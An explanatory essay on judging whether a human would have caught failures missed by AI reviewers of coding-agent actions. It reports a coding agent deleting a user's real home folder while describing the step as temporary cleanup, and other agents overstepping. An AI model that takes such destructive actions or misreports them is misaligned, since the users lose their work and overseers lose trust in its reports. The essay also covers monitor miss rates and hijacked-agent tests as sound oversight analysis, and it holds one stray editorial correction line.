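# Judging whether a human reviewer would have caught an AI failure

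## What it means to say a human would have caught it

An AI reviewer is an AI system that approves, blocks or flags work or actions in place of a person. When one lets something harmful through, people often say that a human would have caught it. This claim is counterfactual, and nobody can check it by observation because no human made the decision. The right fix still depends on whether the claim is true.

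In an invented case, an engineer asks a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands on her computer, to test an installer. To keep the installer away from her files, the agent sets `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of her personal folder, to a temporary folder. After the test passes, the agent asks to run `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes the folder at that location and everything in it without confirmation. The agent describes this step as removing the temporary folder, but the new setting applied only to the earlier command, and `$HOME` now points to her real folder again. An AI reviewer checks the request against the session so far, finds a temporary folder and a cleanup step, and approves it. The engineer loses two weeks of work that she had not backed up.

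The agent's mistake in the example is real. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI attributed a handful of reports of deleted files to GPT-5.6 trying to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory and then deleting the real home directory. This mostly happened with no AI reviewer switched on, so the reviewer in the example is invented. Human approval doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* recounts an October 2025 report in which a coding agent deleted every file its user owned. Permission prompts were on, and the user had approved the command.

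### Prediction error and shared failure

To say the engineer would have caught the deletion is to say that, if the request had come to her, she would have noticed the error, recognised it as one and stopped it before it did harm. An agent that keeps working while a request waits for a verdict may do the damage before the refusal arrives. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends human checkpoints only where intervention can still change the outcome.

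If the human reviewer would have caught the failure, the AI reviewer standing in for her made a prediction error. On this view, the AI reviewer's job is to give the answer she would have given, and it approved something she would have stopped. If she would have approved it too, the failure is shared, and the human approval step had the same weakness before any AI took over.

After a prediction error, the company can retrain the AI reviewer on such cases, rewrite its instructions, or send those cases to people. Some engineers already choose to review such cases themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who turns off automatic review when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Checking by hand only helps if the person checking would catch the error.

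After a shared failure, bringing back a human reviewer mostly adds delay. It is better to change what any reviewer sees or what the agent can do. In the example, the request could show the actual path, `/home/anna`, instead of the variable. The company could also back up the folder every hour, or forbid recursive deletes, as engineers at the self-driving company Nuro do, according to Vorwerck.

Better information can help reviewers catch many more of these failures, but not all of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. With an ordinary approval prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With a display of the original restriction, the exact action and the combined consequence of the steps so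 far, they approved 24.2%. Most of that improvement also appeared with a plain log of the same facts in time order, where the rate was 32.5%, and the remaining difference could be chance. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the display (85.8%, down from 91.7%). Almost a quarter of the unsafe requests still got through, and limits on the agent look like a better way to stop those.

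The type of failure doesn't always indicate the right repair. An AI reviewer can make a prediction error because it had less information than the person would have had, and retraining can't supply the missing information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer for the company's own coding agent that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands, partly so that hostile text in the output cannot influence it. As a result, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up, while a person at the terminal could scroll up and check.

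### How an AI reviewer takes over the approval step

Auto-review, a feature OpenAI released in April 2026 for its coding agent Codex, is a clear example. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. It needs approval to do anything else, such as reach the network. Before Auto-review, it asked the user. When Auto-review is on, the request goes to a second agent instead. This reviewer gets a condensed transcript of the session and the exact action, but not Codex's hidden reasoning, and returns a verdict with a rationale. If the reviewer denies the request, Codex must find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row interrupt the work.

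OpenAI's manual page *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This makes the comparison with a human reviewer unusually direct, because the AI reviewer receives the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI:

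| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the AI reviewer | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer path | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody. Now three do.

A harmful action among the 9,280 would have escaped both the human reviewer and the AI one, since neither sees it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works differently. Its manual mode asks before modifying files, while its automatic mode allows edits inside the project folder without review. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested the automatic mode and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something never reached the AI reviewer. If one of those actions does harm, it would be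 odd to say that the AI reviewer mispredicted what a human would decide, because it gave no verdict. The fault lies in where the company put the checkpoint, since a user in manual mode would have had a chance to object.

OpenAI also compared its AI reviewer with real users. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. This is good evidence that it seldom gets in the way, but almost no evidence about the deletion in the example, because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. Trębacz and colleagues present the figure as a measure of usability and note that the company's own traffic contains too few dangerous cases to test safety. They tested safety on synthetic cases instead, and the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. But those cases were labeled in advance with "deny" as the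 right answer, which doesn't establish that the user would have denied them.

### Which human?

The reference reviewer is the human whose verdict the investigator is imagining, and the answer can flip with the choice.

The most obvious human to consider is the engineer on duty that afternoon, with whatever was on her screen. Suppose the deletion was her sixtieth request of the day and the other fifty-nine were harmless. The agent's note mentions a temporary folder, she remembers the agent making one, and she clicks approve. She and the agent would then share the failure. None of this would surprise me, and most engineers would react in roughly the same way.

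[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read only: "That would be a shared failure."]

Her lapse would not be unusual. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in the company's own test of human approvals, most testers let a dangerous command through.

An average colleague is less clearly defined but easier to study, because a researcher can show the same request to many colleagues and count how many catch the problem. Anthropic used this kind of reference reviewer when it asked whether its automatic mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". If two in ten of the engineer's colleagues would have stopped the deletion, "a human would have caught it" is true of those two but not of colleagues in general.

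An attentive expert with nothing else to do would probably have stopped the command, because people who have worked at a command line for years know that `$HOME` normally means their own folder and are alarmed to see `rm -rf` next to it. If this expert is the standard, the same approval counts as a prediction error. How good Anthropic's figures look also depends on which reviewer they are compared with. Its AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic wrote that this is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

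"A human would have caught it" can also refer to the reviewer that the company's rules require. Suppose the security policy says that a second engineer, with time to look and authority to refuse, examines every destructive command. That engineer would have asked which folder the command deletes. But perhaps nobody ever did the job as the policy describes it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement. Comparing the AI with a fictional reviewer makes it look like a step down even if it did no worse than the real one. The comparison does show that the company was breaking its own rules, possibly long before it installed any AI.

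Which human reviewer to consider depends on what the investigator wants to decide. If the question is whether to put a person back in the process, the relevant reviewer is the person who would actually do the work, under the conditions they would have. If the question is whether the company kept its promises, it is the reviewer described in the company's policy. Either way, it is safer to choose before going through the evidence, because hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, makes it easy to imagine the most careful reviewer.

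### Would have and should have

"A human would have caught it" can be a prediction about a particular person or a judgement about what a competent person ought to do. English courts have had to distinguish the two. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a 1997 House of Lords case, a two-year-old boy in hospital with croup twice had difficulty breathing. Staff notified Dr Horn, but she did not attend. He then had a third episode and a cardiac arrest, which putting a tube into his airway might have prevented. Dr Horn's side admitted that failing to attend was negligent, but argued that she would not have inserted the tube anyway, so her absence made no difference.

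In a passage that Hong Kong Polytechnic University reproduces, Lord Browne-Wilkinson set out two questions for the trial judge. The predictive question was what Dr Horn would have done if she had attended. The normative question was, if she would not have intubated, "would that have been negligent?" The usual English standard of medical care asks whether a responsible body of doctors would support the decision. That standard is irrelevant to the predictive question, which is a question of fact about one doctor, but it applies to the normative question. The judge found responsible opinion on both sides of the normative question, and the claim failed. The House of Lords upheld the result.

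Without the normative question, a defendant could avoid liability for one careless act by saying that she would have followed it with another. A company could try to defend its AI reviewer in the same way, by saying that its staff would also have clicked approve. In the opening case that may well be true of the engineer, which would make the loss a shared failure. But the approval would still be unacceptable, because anyone who approves a recursive delete should find out what it deletes.

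The answers can also differ in the other direction. An engineer who refuses every deletion out of habit would stop even a harmful one that no competent reviewer had reason to suspect. An AI reviewer that approved that deletion would, by definition, have made a prediction error, but retraining it to imitate her would mostly make it refuse harmless requests.

### Disagreements and undecided cases

A disagreement between a human and an AI reviewer does not necessarily mean that either has made a mistake. Some disagreements are intended. For example, OpenAI's reviewer considers a user's explicit override, but it can deny the action again if the policy puts that class of action beyond the user's authority.

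Other cases depend on what the user meant. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its AI reviewer to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A user who did mean the shared branches would have approved the deletion, even though the AI reviewer would be right about the risk. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, by contrast, the AI reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The person on duty has an advantage over any expert in judging consent, because she knows what she meant.

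A "miss" on a safety test may not be a reviewer's mistake. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to their tests of hijacked agents, the share of cases denied fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) replayed records of past decisions under different approval policies in *Guarded Commits*, and they describe disagreement as "a proxy for review outcome, not a measure of correctness". To call one side wrong, an investigator needs something besides the two verdicts, such as a restriction the user had stated or a written policy.

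Sometimes there may be no right answer about what a user would have said if asked. The stress test by Ji and colleagues used 128 requests that deliberately left the target, reach or risk of an action open, and 81.0% of the actions that should have been stopped got past the automatic mode. Every case in the benchmark has a right answer because it comes with an answer key. But a real user who types such a request may never have thought about its scope, so her answer might depend on how the question was worded.

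In other cases an answer existed but the evidence for it is gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a log may record an approval but not what the reviewer saw. In the case of the deleted folder, the answer depends largely on whether the engineer's prompt would have shown the full path or only `$HOME`. If the prompt can't be reconstructed, nobody can say with much confidence what she would have done with it.

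The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built returns "unknown" rather than "violation" when its record of where a file came from is incomplete. Investigators need an equivalent verdict for cases they can't decide. Calling such a case a shared failure excuses the AI reviewer without evidence, and calling it a prediction error may hand the work back to people who would do no better. The monitor can block unknown actions along with forbidden ones, but an investigator has no similar safe default because the loss has already happened.

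Even a complete record may not settle whether a reviewer would have caught the failure. The same engineer might stop the deletion if it were the third request she reviewed that day but approve it if it were the sixtieth. In that case, we could say only how likely she was to catch it.

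## The question in terms of probability

Suppose the engineer stops 88 of every 100 harmful requests that reach her. Her chance of stopping the deletion may be lower than 88%, because the AI reviewer had already missed this request, and the requests it misses may be harder than most for her as well. An investigator therefore needs the conditional catch rate, which is the share of the AI reviewer's misses that a human reviewer would catch. The misses a human would catch are prediction errors, and the rest are shared failures.

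In the study of causation, this quantity is called the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, first published in 2000, define it as the probability that an event y would not have occurred without x, given that both occurred. Here x is the use of an AI reviewer in the person's place, and y is the harmful error getting through. The probability of necessity is then the chance that a person would have stopped the error, given that the AI reviewer let it through. Courts face the same kind of question when they decide whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have survived without it.

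### Two outcomes for every error

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. Each error has two potential outcomes, one if the AI reviewer checks it and one if the reference reviewer does. For the deletion, we know what happened under AI review but not what would have happened under the engineer's review.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains the difficulty with the example of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. Whether the aspirin cured her depends on whether she would have recovered without it, and nobody can observe her both taking it and not taking it. Suppose that in a large trial 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. Ann can use these figures to decide what to do about her next headache, but she can conclude only that the chance that aspirin cured her last one is between 60% and 100%. *From Statistical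 Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible group data would leave a range of this kind.

An error is easier to study than a headache because a company can show the same request to a person later. That person's answer is only evidence about the missing outcome, because a colleague who sees the request a month later isn't in the same position as the engineer at her sixtieth prompt, and the engineer herself now knows what the command did.

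The question also needs a definite alternative, because the answer depends on what would have happened instead. Dawid and colleagues point out that Ann might have taken three aspirins instead of two, or lain down with a wet towel on her head. In a review case, choosing the reference reviewer defines the alternative.

### What the two miss rates allow

Suppose a company tests its AI reviewer and its engineers separately on the same 1,000 known errors, but records only how many each missed. The AI reviewer missed 200, so its miss rate, a, is 0.20. The engineers missed 120, so their miss rate, h, is 0.12. How many of the AI reviewer's 200 misses did the engineers catch?

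At worst, all 120 of the engineers' misses are among those 200 errors, so they caught the other 80, or 40%. At best, none are, and they caught all 200. If the misses are independent, the engineers missed 12% of these errors, the same rate as for any others, and caught 88%.

| How the misses overlap | Both miss | Only the AI reviewer misses | Only the person misses | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
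| As much as possible | 120 | 80 | 0 | 40% |
| Independently | 24 | 176 | 96 | 88% |
| Not at all | 0 | 200 | 120 | 100% |

Let a be the share of errors that the AI reviewer misses, h the share that the person misses, and j the share that both miss. The person catches a − j of the errors that the AI reviewer missed, so the conditional catch rate is (a − j)/a, or 1 − j/a. Since j can't be larger than a or h, the rate is at least max(0, 1 − h/a). At least one of them misses a + h − j of the errors. That share can't exceed 1, so j is at least a + h − 1, and the rate is at most min(1, (1 − h)/a). Tian and Pearl derive the same bounds for the probability of necessity and prove that tightening them requires more data or stronger assumptions.

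The lower bound passes 50% only when the AI reviewer misses more than twice as many errors as the person. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this threshold, holding a drug responsible if it more than doubles the risk. In the example the ratio is 1.67, so the totals don't show whether a person would probably have caught a given miss. If the person misses more errors than the AI reviewer, say 30% against 20%, the range is 0% to 100%, so a person who does worse overall could still catch every error the AI reviewer misses.

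If we also assume that people catch everything the AI reviewer catches, the range narrows to a single number, and the conditional catch rate is exactly 40%. Tian and Pearl call the equivalent assumption about a drug "no prevention", meaning that the drug never saves anyone who would otherwise have died. The assumption is hard to believe for people clicking through prompts. When Anthropic gave its testers and its AI reviewer the same dangerous commands, the testers approved most of those that the AI reviewer blocked.

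### Why misses overlap

The 88% figure will usually be too high, because some errors are hard for everybody to catch. It is attractive because calculating it requires no information about the overlap.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains why people looking for faults in a program may miss the same ones. If one check misses a fault, the fault is probably hard to find, so a second check is more likely to miss it too. This can happen even if neither checker influences the other.

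For example, suppose 800 of the company's 1,000 errors are easy and 200 are hard. The AI reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, while the person misses 5% and 40%. The AI reviewer still misses 200 errors in total and the person still misses 120. But 160 of the AI reviewer's 200 misses are hard errors. The person catches 96 of those and 38 of the 40 easy ones, for a total of 134, or 67%. The mixture of easy and hard errors lowers the conditional catch rate from 88% to 67%, even though neither reviewer's total changes.

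In general, j equals a × h plus a covariance, which measures how far the errors that are hard for the AI reviewer to catch are also hard for the person to catch. In the example, the covariance is 0.042, which raises the share of errors that both miss from 2.4% to 6.6%. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses the same equation for a person and a computer looking for signs of cancer on breast X-rays.

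In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) recount in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*. A person and an AI system may also fail together, despite their differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, expect even reviewers with no components in common to miss the same hard cases. Amoei and colleagues add that a model trained largely on medical texts written by people may learn the habits of thought that mislead doctors.

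AI systems clearly share misses with each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used errors planted in real scientific papers and found an average correlation of 0.39 between what any two AI reviewing systems detected. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the formula that turns a correlation ρ into an overlap:

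j = ah + ρ√(a(1 − a)h(1 − h))

With a = 0.20, h = 0.12 and ρ = 0.39, the human reviewer would catch 63% of the AI's failures. This is only an illustration, because a person and an AI system may be less alike than two AI systems. Nuclear engineers have their own formulas for dependence between checks.

Two reviewers can also miss fewer of the same errors than chance predicts. Littlewood and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 63 computer science students looked for planted errors in two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by running tests. In one program, a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9% of the errors, close to the 19.4% that independence predicts. In the other, they would both miss 17.9%, below the predicted 21.7%. Readers missed 70% of the errors in code that described sections of a train's route and testers missed only 29%, but testers did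 worse on the remaining errors. A person could likewise catch failures that an AI reviewer tends to miss, for instance if she can read command output that the AI reviewer never receives.

If the company records each error, it can count the cases that both the reviewer and the model got wrong. Amoei and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical hospital that checks 1,000 cases and finds the doctors wrong on 9.5%, the AI model wrong on 7.5% and both wrong on 1.5%. Based on the first two figures alone, the doctors could have been right on anywhere from none to all of the cases the model got wrong. The third figure shows that they were right on 80% of them, compared with the 90.5% expected if the doctors' and model's errors were independent. But that third figure is based on only 15 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. If the model's error rate is treated as exact,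 this interval implies that the doctors were right on between 67% and 88% of the cases the model got wrong.

### Replacing the AI reviewer or adding a person after it

After an incident, a company can replace the AI reviewer with a person, or keep it and have a person check whatever it approves. If a person replaces it, the total miss rate is h, or 12% in the example, regardless of the overlap. If a person checks after it, an error gets through only when both miss it. The total miss rate is then a × (1 − c), where c is the conditional catch rate:

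| Conditional catch rate | Miss rate with the AI reviewer alone | With a person instead | With a person after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 67% | 20% | 12% | 6.6% |
| 88% | 20% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 20% | 12% | 0% |

Replacing the AI reviewer with a person also lets through the errors that only the AI reviewer would have caught. In the example with easy and hard errors, the person catches 134 errors that the AI reviewer missed but misses 54 that it would have caught, so 80 fewer errors get through. If the person missed more errors than the AI reviewer does, more would get through in total, even though she would catch some that it missed. So even if a human would have caught this failure, putting humans back in charge of approvals might not make the company safer.

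An AI reviewer like OpenAI's approves nearly every request it sees, so adding a person to check its approvals would bring back almost all the prompts people used to answer, even though adding one looks better in theory.

The calculation also assumes that she checks as carefully as she would on her own. Strigini and colleagues warn that people may become complacent about a machine's output. In their example, a person reads X-rays on which a computer has marked suspicious areas. Their illustrative figures imply that the reader misses 16% of cancers when the computer has marked the relevant areas and 46% when it hasn't. Some of that gap comes from difficult X-rays and some may come from reliance on the marks, but the totals don't show how much comes from each. Amoei and colleagues recommend that doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's.

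In the company's case, adding the person to the AI reviewer would do better than replacing it with her unless she missed at least 60% of the errors it passed.

### The steps of a catch

When nobody has measured the conditional catch rate, an investigator can try to build it from the things that have to go right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: the overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows about the risk and what would avert it, is in control of her own actions, and wants to prevent the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's ability to act from whether a workable intervention is still available. For a single request, these conditions come down to five steps. The chances below are invented for the engineer and the deleted folder:

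| Step | What it means here | Chance, given the steps before |
|---|---|---|
| The case reaches her | No standing rule lets the command run without a prompt | 95% |
| The evidence is visible | Her screen shows enough to work out which folder `$HOME` means | 60% |
| She notices the problem | She looks at the command as well as the agent's description of it | 50% |
| She understands it | She realises that the command would delete her real folder | 80% |
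| She stops it in time | She refuses before the command runs | 95% |

Her chance of catching the error is the product of these probabilities, 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 22%, even though each step is at least 50% likely to succeed.

The breakdown also gives a rough idea of what would help. Her chance would rise to 36% if the screen always showed enough to identify the folder, but only to 27% if training ensured that she understood every problem she noticed. Some evidence may be available but impractical to use, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes the lack of a practical way to check among the reasons that a person in the process may not help.

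The chances have to describe errors that the AI reviewer missed. If it missed the deletion because the request showed only `$HOME`, a person would probably also have worse evidence than average in such cases, and a figure based on all errors would be too high. It may also be hard to measure each step separately. Strigini and colleagues split the X-ray reader's task into detecting a suspicious feature and classifying it, but doubted that readers consciously do one and then the other. An investigator may have to estimate a single chance for noticing and understanding.

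### From a class of errors to one case

Suppose the company has measured a conditional catch rate of 67%. That average could arise because its engineers have a 67% chance of catching each of the AI reviewer's misses. It could also arise because they always catch two-thirds of them and never catch the rest. In that case, the outcome for the deletion was certain, and the 67% reflects only the investigator's ignorance of which group it belonged to.

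An average can be badly misleading when people choose which cases get which treatment. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests that the drug caused only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. But among 2,000 patients who decided for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't. At the trial's 1.4% death rate, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. The probability that the drug killed Mr. A is therefore 100%.

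Something similar could happen with an AI reviewer if engineers, like the one at Gusto, keep sessions on live infrastructure for themselves. A catch rate measured over all sessions could then be wrong for the errors the AI reviewer received.

Facts about the case can narrow the range. *Causes of Effects* (2021) describes the basic method, which is to calculate the bounds using only the rates for cases with the same known characteristics. Suppose the company knows that the deletion was a hard error. The AI reviewer missed 160 of the 200 hard errors and the person missed 80. Because the AI reviewer caught only 40 hard errors, at least 40 of her 80 misses must be among the 160 it missed, and at most all 80 are. She therefore caught between 80 and 120 of those 160, or 50% to 75%. For an easy error, the range is 0% to 100%. If the company has separate totals for easy and hard errors but can't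 tell which kind the deletion was, the range is 40% to 80%, which is narrower than the original 40% to 100%.

Data on what happens between cause and effect can also help. In one example from Dawid and colleagues, measurements of an intermediate step lowered the upper limit for Ann's aspirin from 100% to 76%. For the deletion, the session's records might settle some of the intermediate steps. If they establish that the request would have reached the engineer with the full path displayed, her chance of catching it rises from 22% to 38%. If a standing rule would have let the command run without a prompt, her chance was zero.

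Each added detail makes the class of past cases more relevant but smaller, so the estimates become less certain. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8". An investigator is in the same position if they have the totals for easy and hard errors but don't know which kind the deletion was.

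## Experiments on judging with the outcome known

An investigator who can say only that the engineer had between a 40% and 80% chance of catching the deletion may try to settle the question by reading the request and asking whether it looks wrong. It will look wrong because the investigator already knows the folder is gone. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome shifts people's judgements and have tried several ways to correct for it.

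Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, so it mainly distorts judgments about whether the engineer would have stopped the command. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, so it mainly distorts judgments about whether she should have stopped it.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) describes an experiment with 367 students in Israel. The students read short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know well, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes for each event. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as true, and for three of those groups the report was false.

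Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who didn't know the result. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

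Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable. This is a problem for incident reviews, since most accidents seem improbable beforehand. At the average effect, someone who would have given a 10% chance that the cleanup command pointed at the real folder would give about 18% after learning of the loss.

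The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the description, the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students given no outcome rated it at 4.28. Knowing about the loss probably makes `$HOME` in the deletion request seem more important too. It is the first thing anyone sees after the loss, but that afternoon it was a few characters in the sixtieth prompt.

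Fischhoff then ran two experiments that come closer to an investigator's task. In one, students who had read an outcome had to answer as if they hadn't. In the other, they had to guess what students who didn't know the outcome had answered.

| What the students had to estimate | Students | Average rise for the reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of each outcome | 367 | 10.8 points |
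| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 80 | 9.2 points |
| What other students said without knowing it | 94 | 8.7 points |

The drop from 10.8 points to the other two figures could be due to chance. So when people sincerely try to take the position of an uninformed colleague, they mostly describe what they themselves now think.

Asking the engineer herself may not help either. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to remember their estimates. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. If the engineer says she would have spotted the command, she may be honest but mistaken.

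These students judged how likely an event was, not whether a reviewer would have caught an error. The two judgments are related, because the more obvious a danger seems, the harder it is to believe that anyone would have approved it. But the effect could be larger or smaller for judgments about reviewers.

The original result has also not always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed ones, *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Its pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12.

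The wider literature points to a real but modest hindsight bias. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know an outcome find it more likely than the average person who doesn't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and reported a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. That correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the 2004 estimate.

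Even 0.39 may be somewhat high for incident reviews, because Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. A bias of this size would probably change the verdict only in close cases.

### Outcome bias

Someone who thinks in hindsight that a disaster was likely will naturally think worse of whoever risked it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a bad result also has a direct effect on this judgment by telling people the odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

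Twenty students rated this and other decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. They rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, although all seven had done so.

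In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for both of them, and that they would both win $20 if a red card came up. After hearing how two draws had gone, the students decided whether to let the classmate choose again. When both draws had won, 18 students became more willing and one became less willing. When both had lost, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. Yet in one version, the losing classmate had chosen more sensibly than the winning one. A company faces a similar choice after an incident, and may be making the same mistake if it replaces its AI reviewer after a single loss.

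Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that most people in that situation would have decided to operate. Agreement averaged 4.04 after a success and 3.78 after a death. This result is exploratory and the difference is small, but it bears directly on using the average colleague as a reference reviewer, because it suggests that people think fewer others would have made a decision when they know it turned out badly.

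Baron and Hershey point out that when we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first clue that the decision was bad. But their participants knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so they had no such reason to use the outcome. An investigator who has the full request and the session log is in nearly the same position. The amount of work the engineer lost gives him no further evidence of how carefully anyone read the command.

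Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care, showing each of them only one version of any case. The reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe, according to a US government summary of the study.

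If the engineer's folder had been backed up an hour earlier, she would have lost ten minutes' work instead of two weeks', but the command, the prompt and the approval would have been the same. A panel of senior engineers might not have met at all, and if it had, it would have been more forgiving, judging by the anaesthetists.

Experts on a panel may also disagree with each other. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a talk by Cheney about related studies of malpractice claims. When pairs of reviewers independently read the same files, they agreed only slightly about the quality of care in cases of temporary injury. They agreed better about permanent injuries, but perhaps only because severe harm made both reviewers more inclined to blame. In a third study, reviewers estimated whether various monitoring devices would have prevented each complication,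 a question much like whether a human would have caught an AI failure. Agreement on individual cases was poor. So two experts who agree that anyone would have stopped the deletion may agree because they both know how it ended.

### Which precautions work

Withholding the outcome from reviewers is the most dependable precaution. Fischhoff measured the bias against students who hadn't learned the outcome, so withholding it removes all 10.8 points by design. This is harder in a company than in a laboratory, because engineers asked to look at one command from last Tuesday will guess that something went wrong with it. Investigators can get round this by mixing in ordinary cases that went fine, as radiologists have done when re-reading old scans. When everyone already knows there was an accident, hiding its severity is still worthwhile, since severity alone swayed the anaesthetists.

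*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review of the work that followed the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. When Fischhoff's students were told to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, 9.2 of the 10.8 points of bias remained. Even among participants in the heart study by Aiyer and colleagues who said that outcomes should not count, the gap between success and failure was 0.64 standard deviations, though there were only 44 of them.

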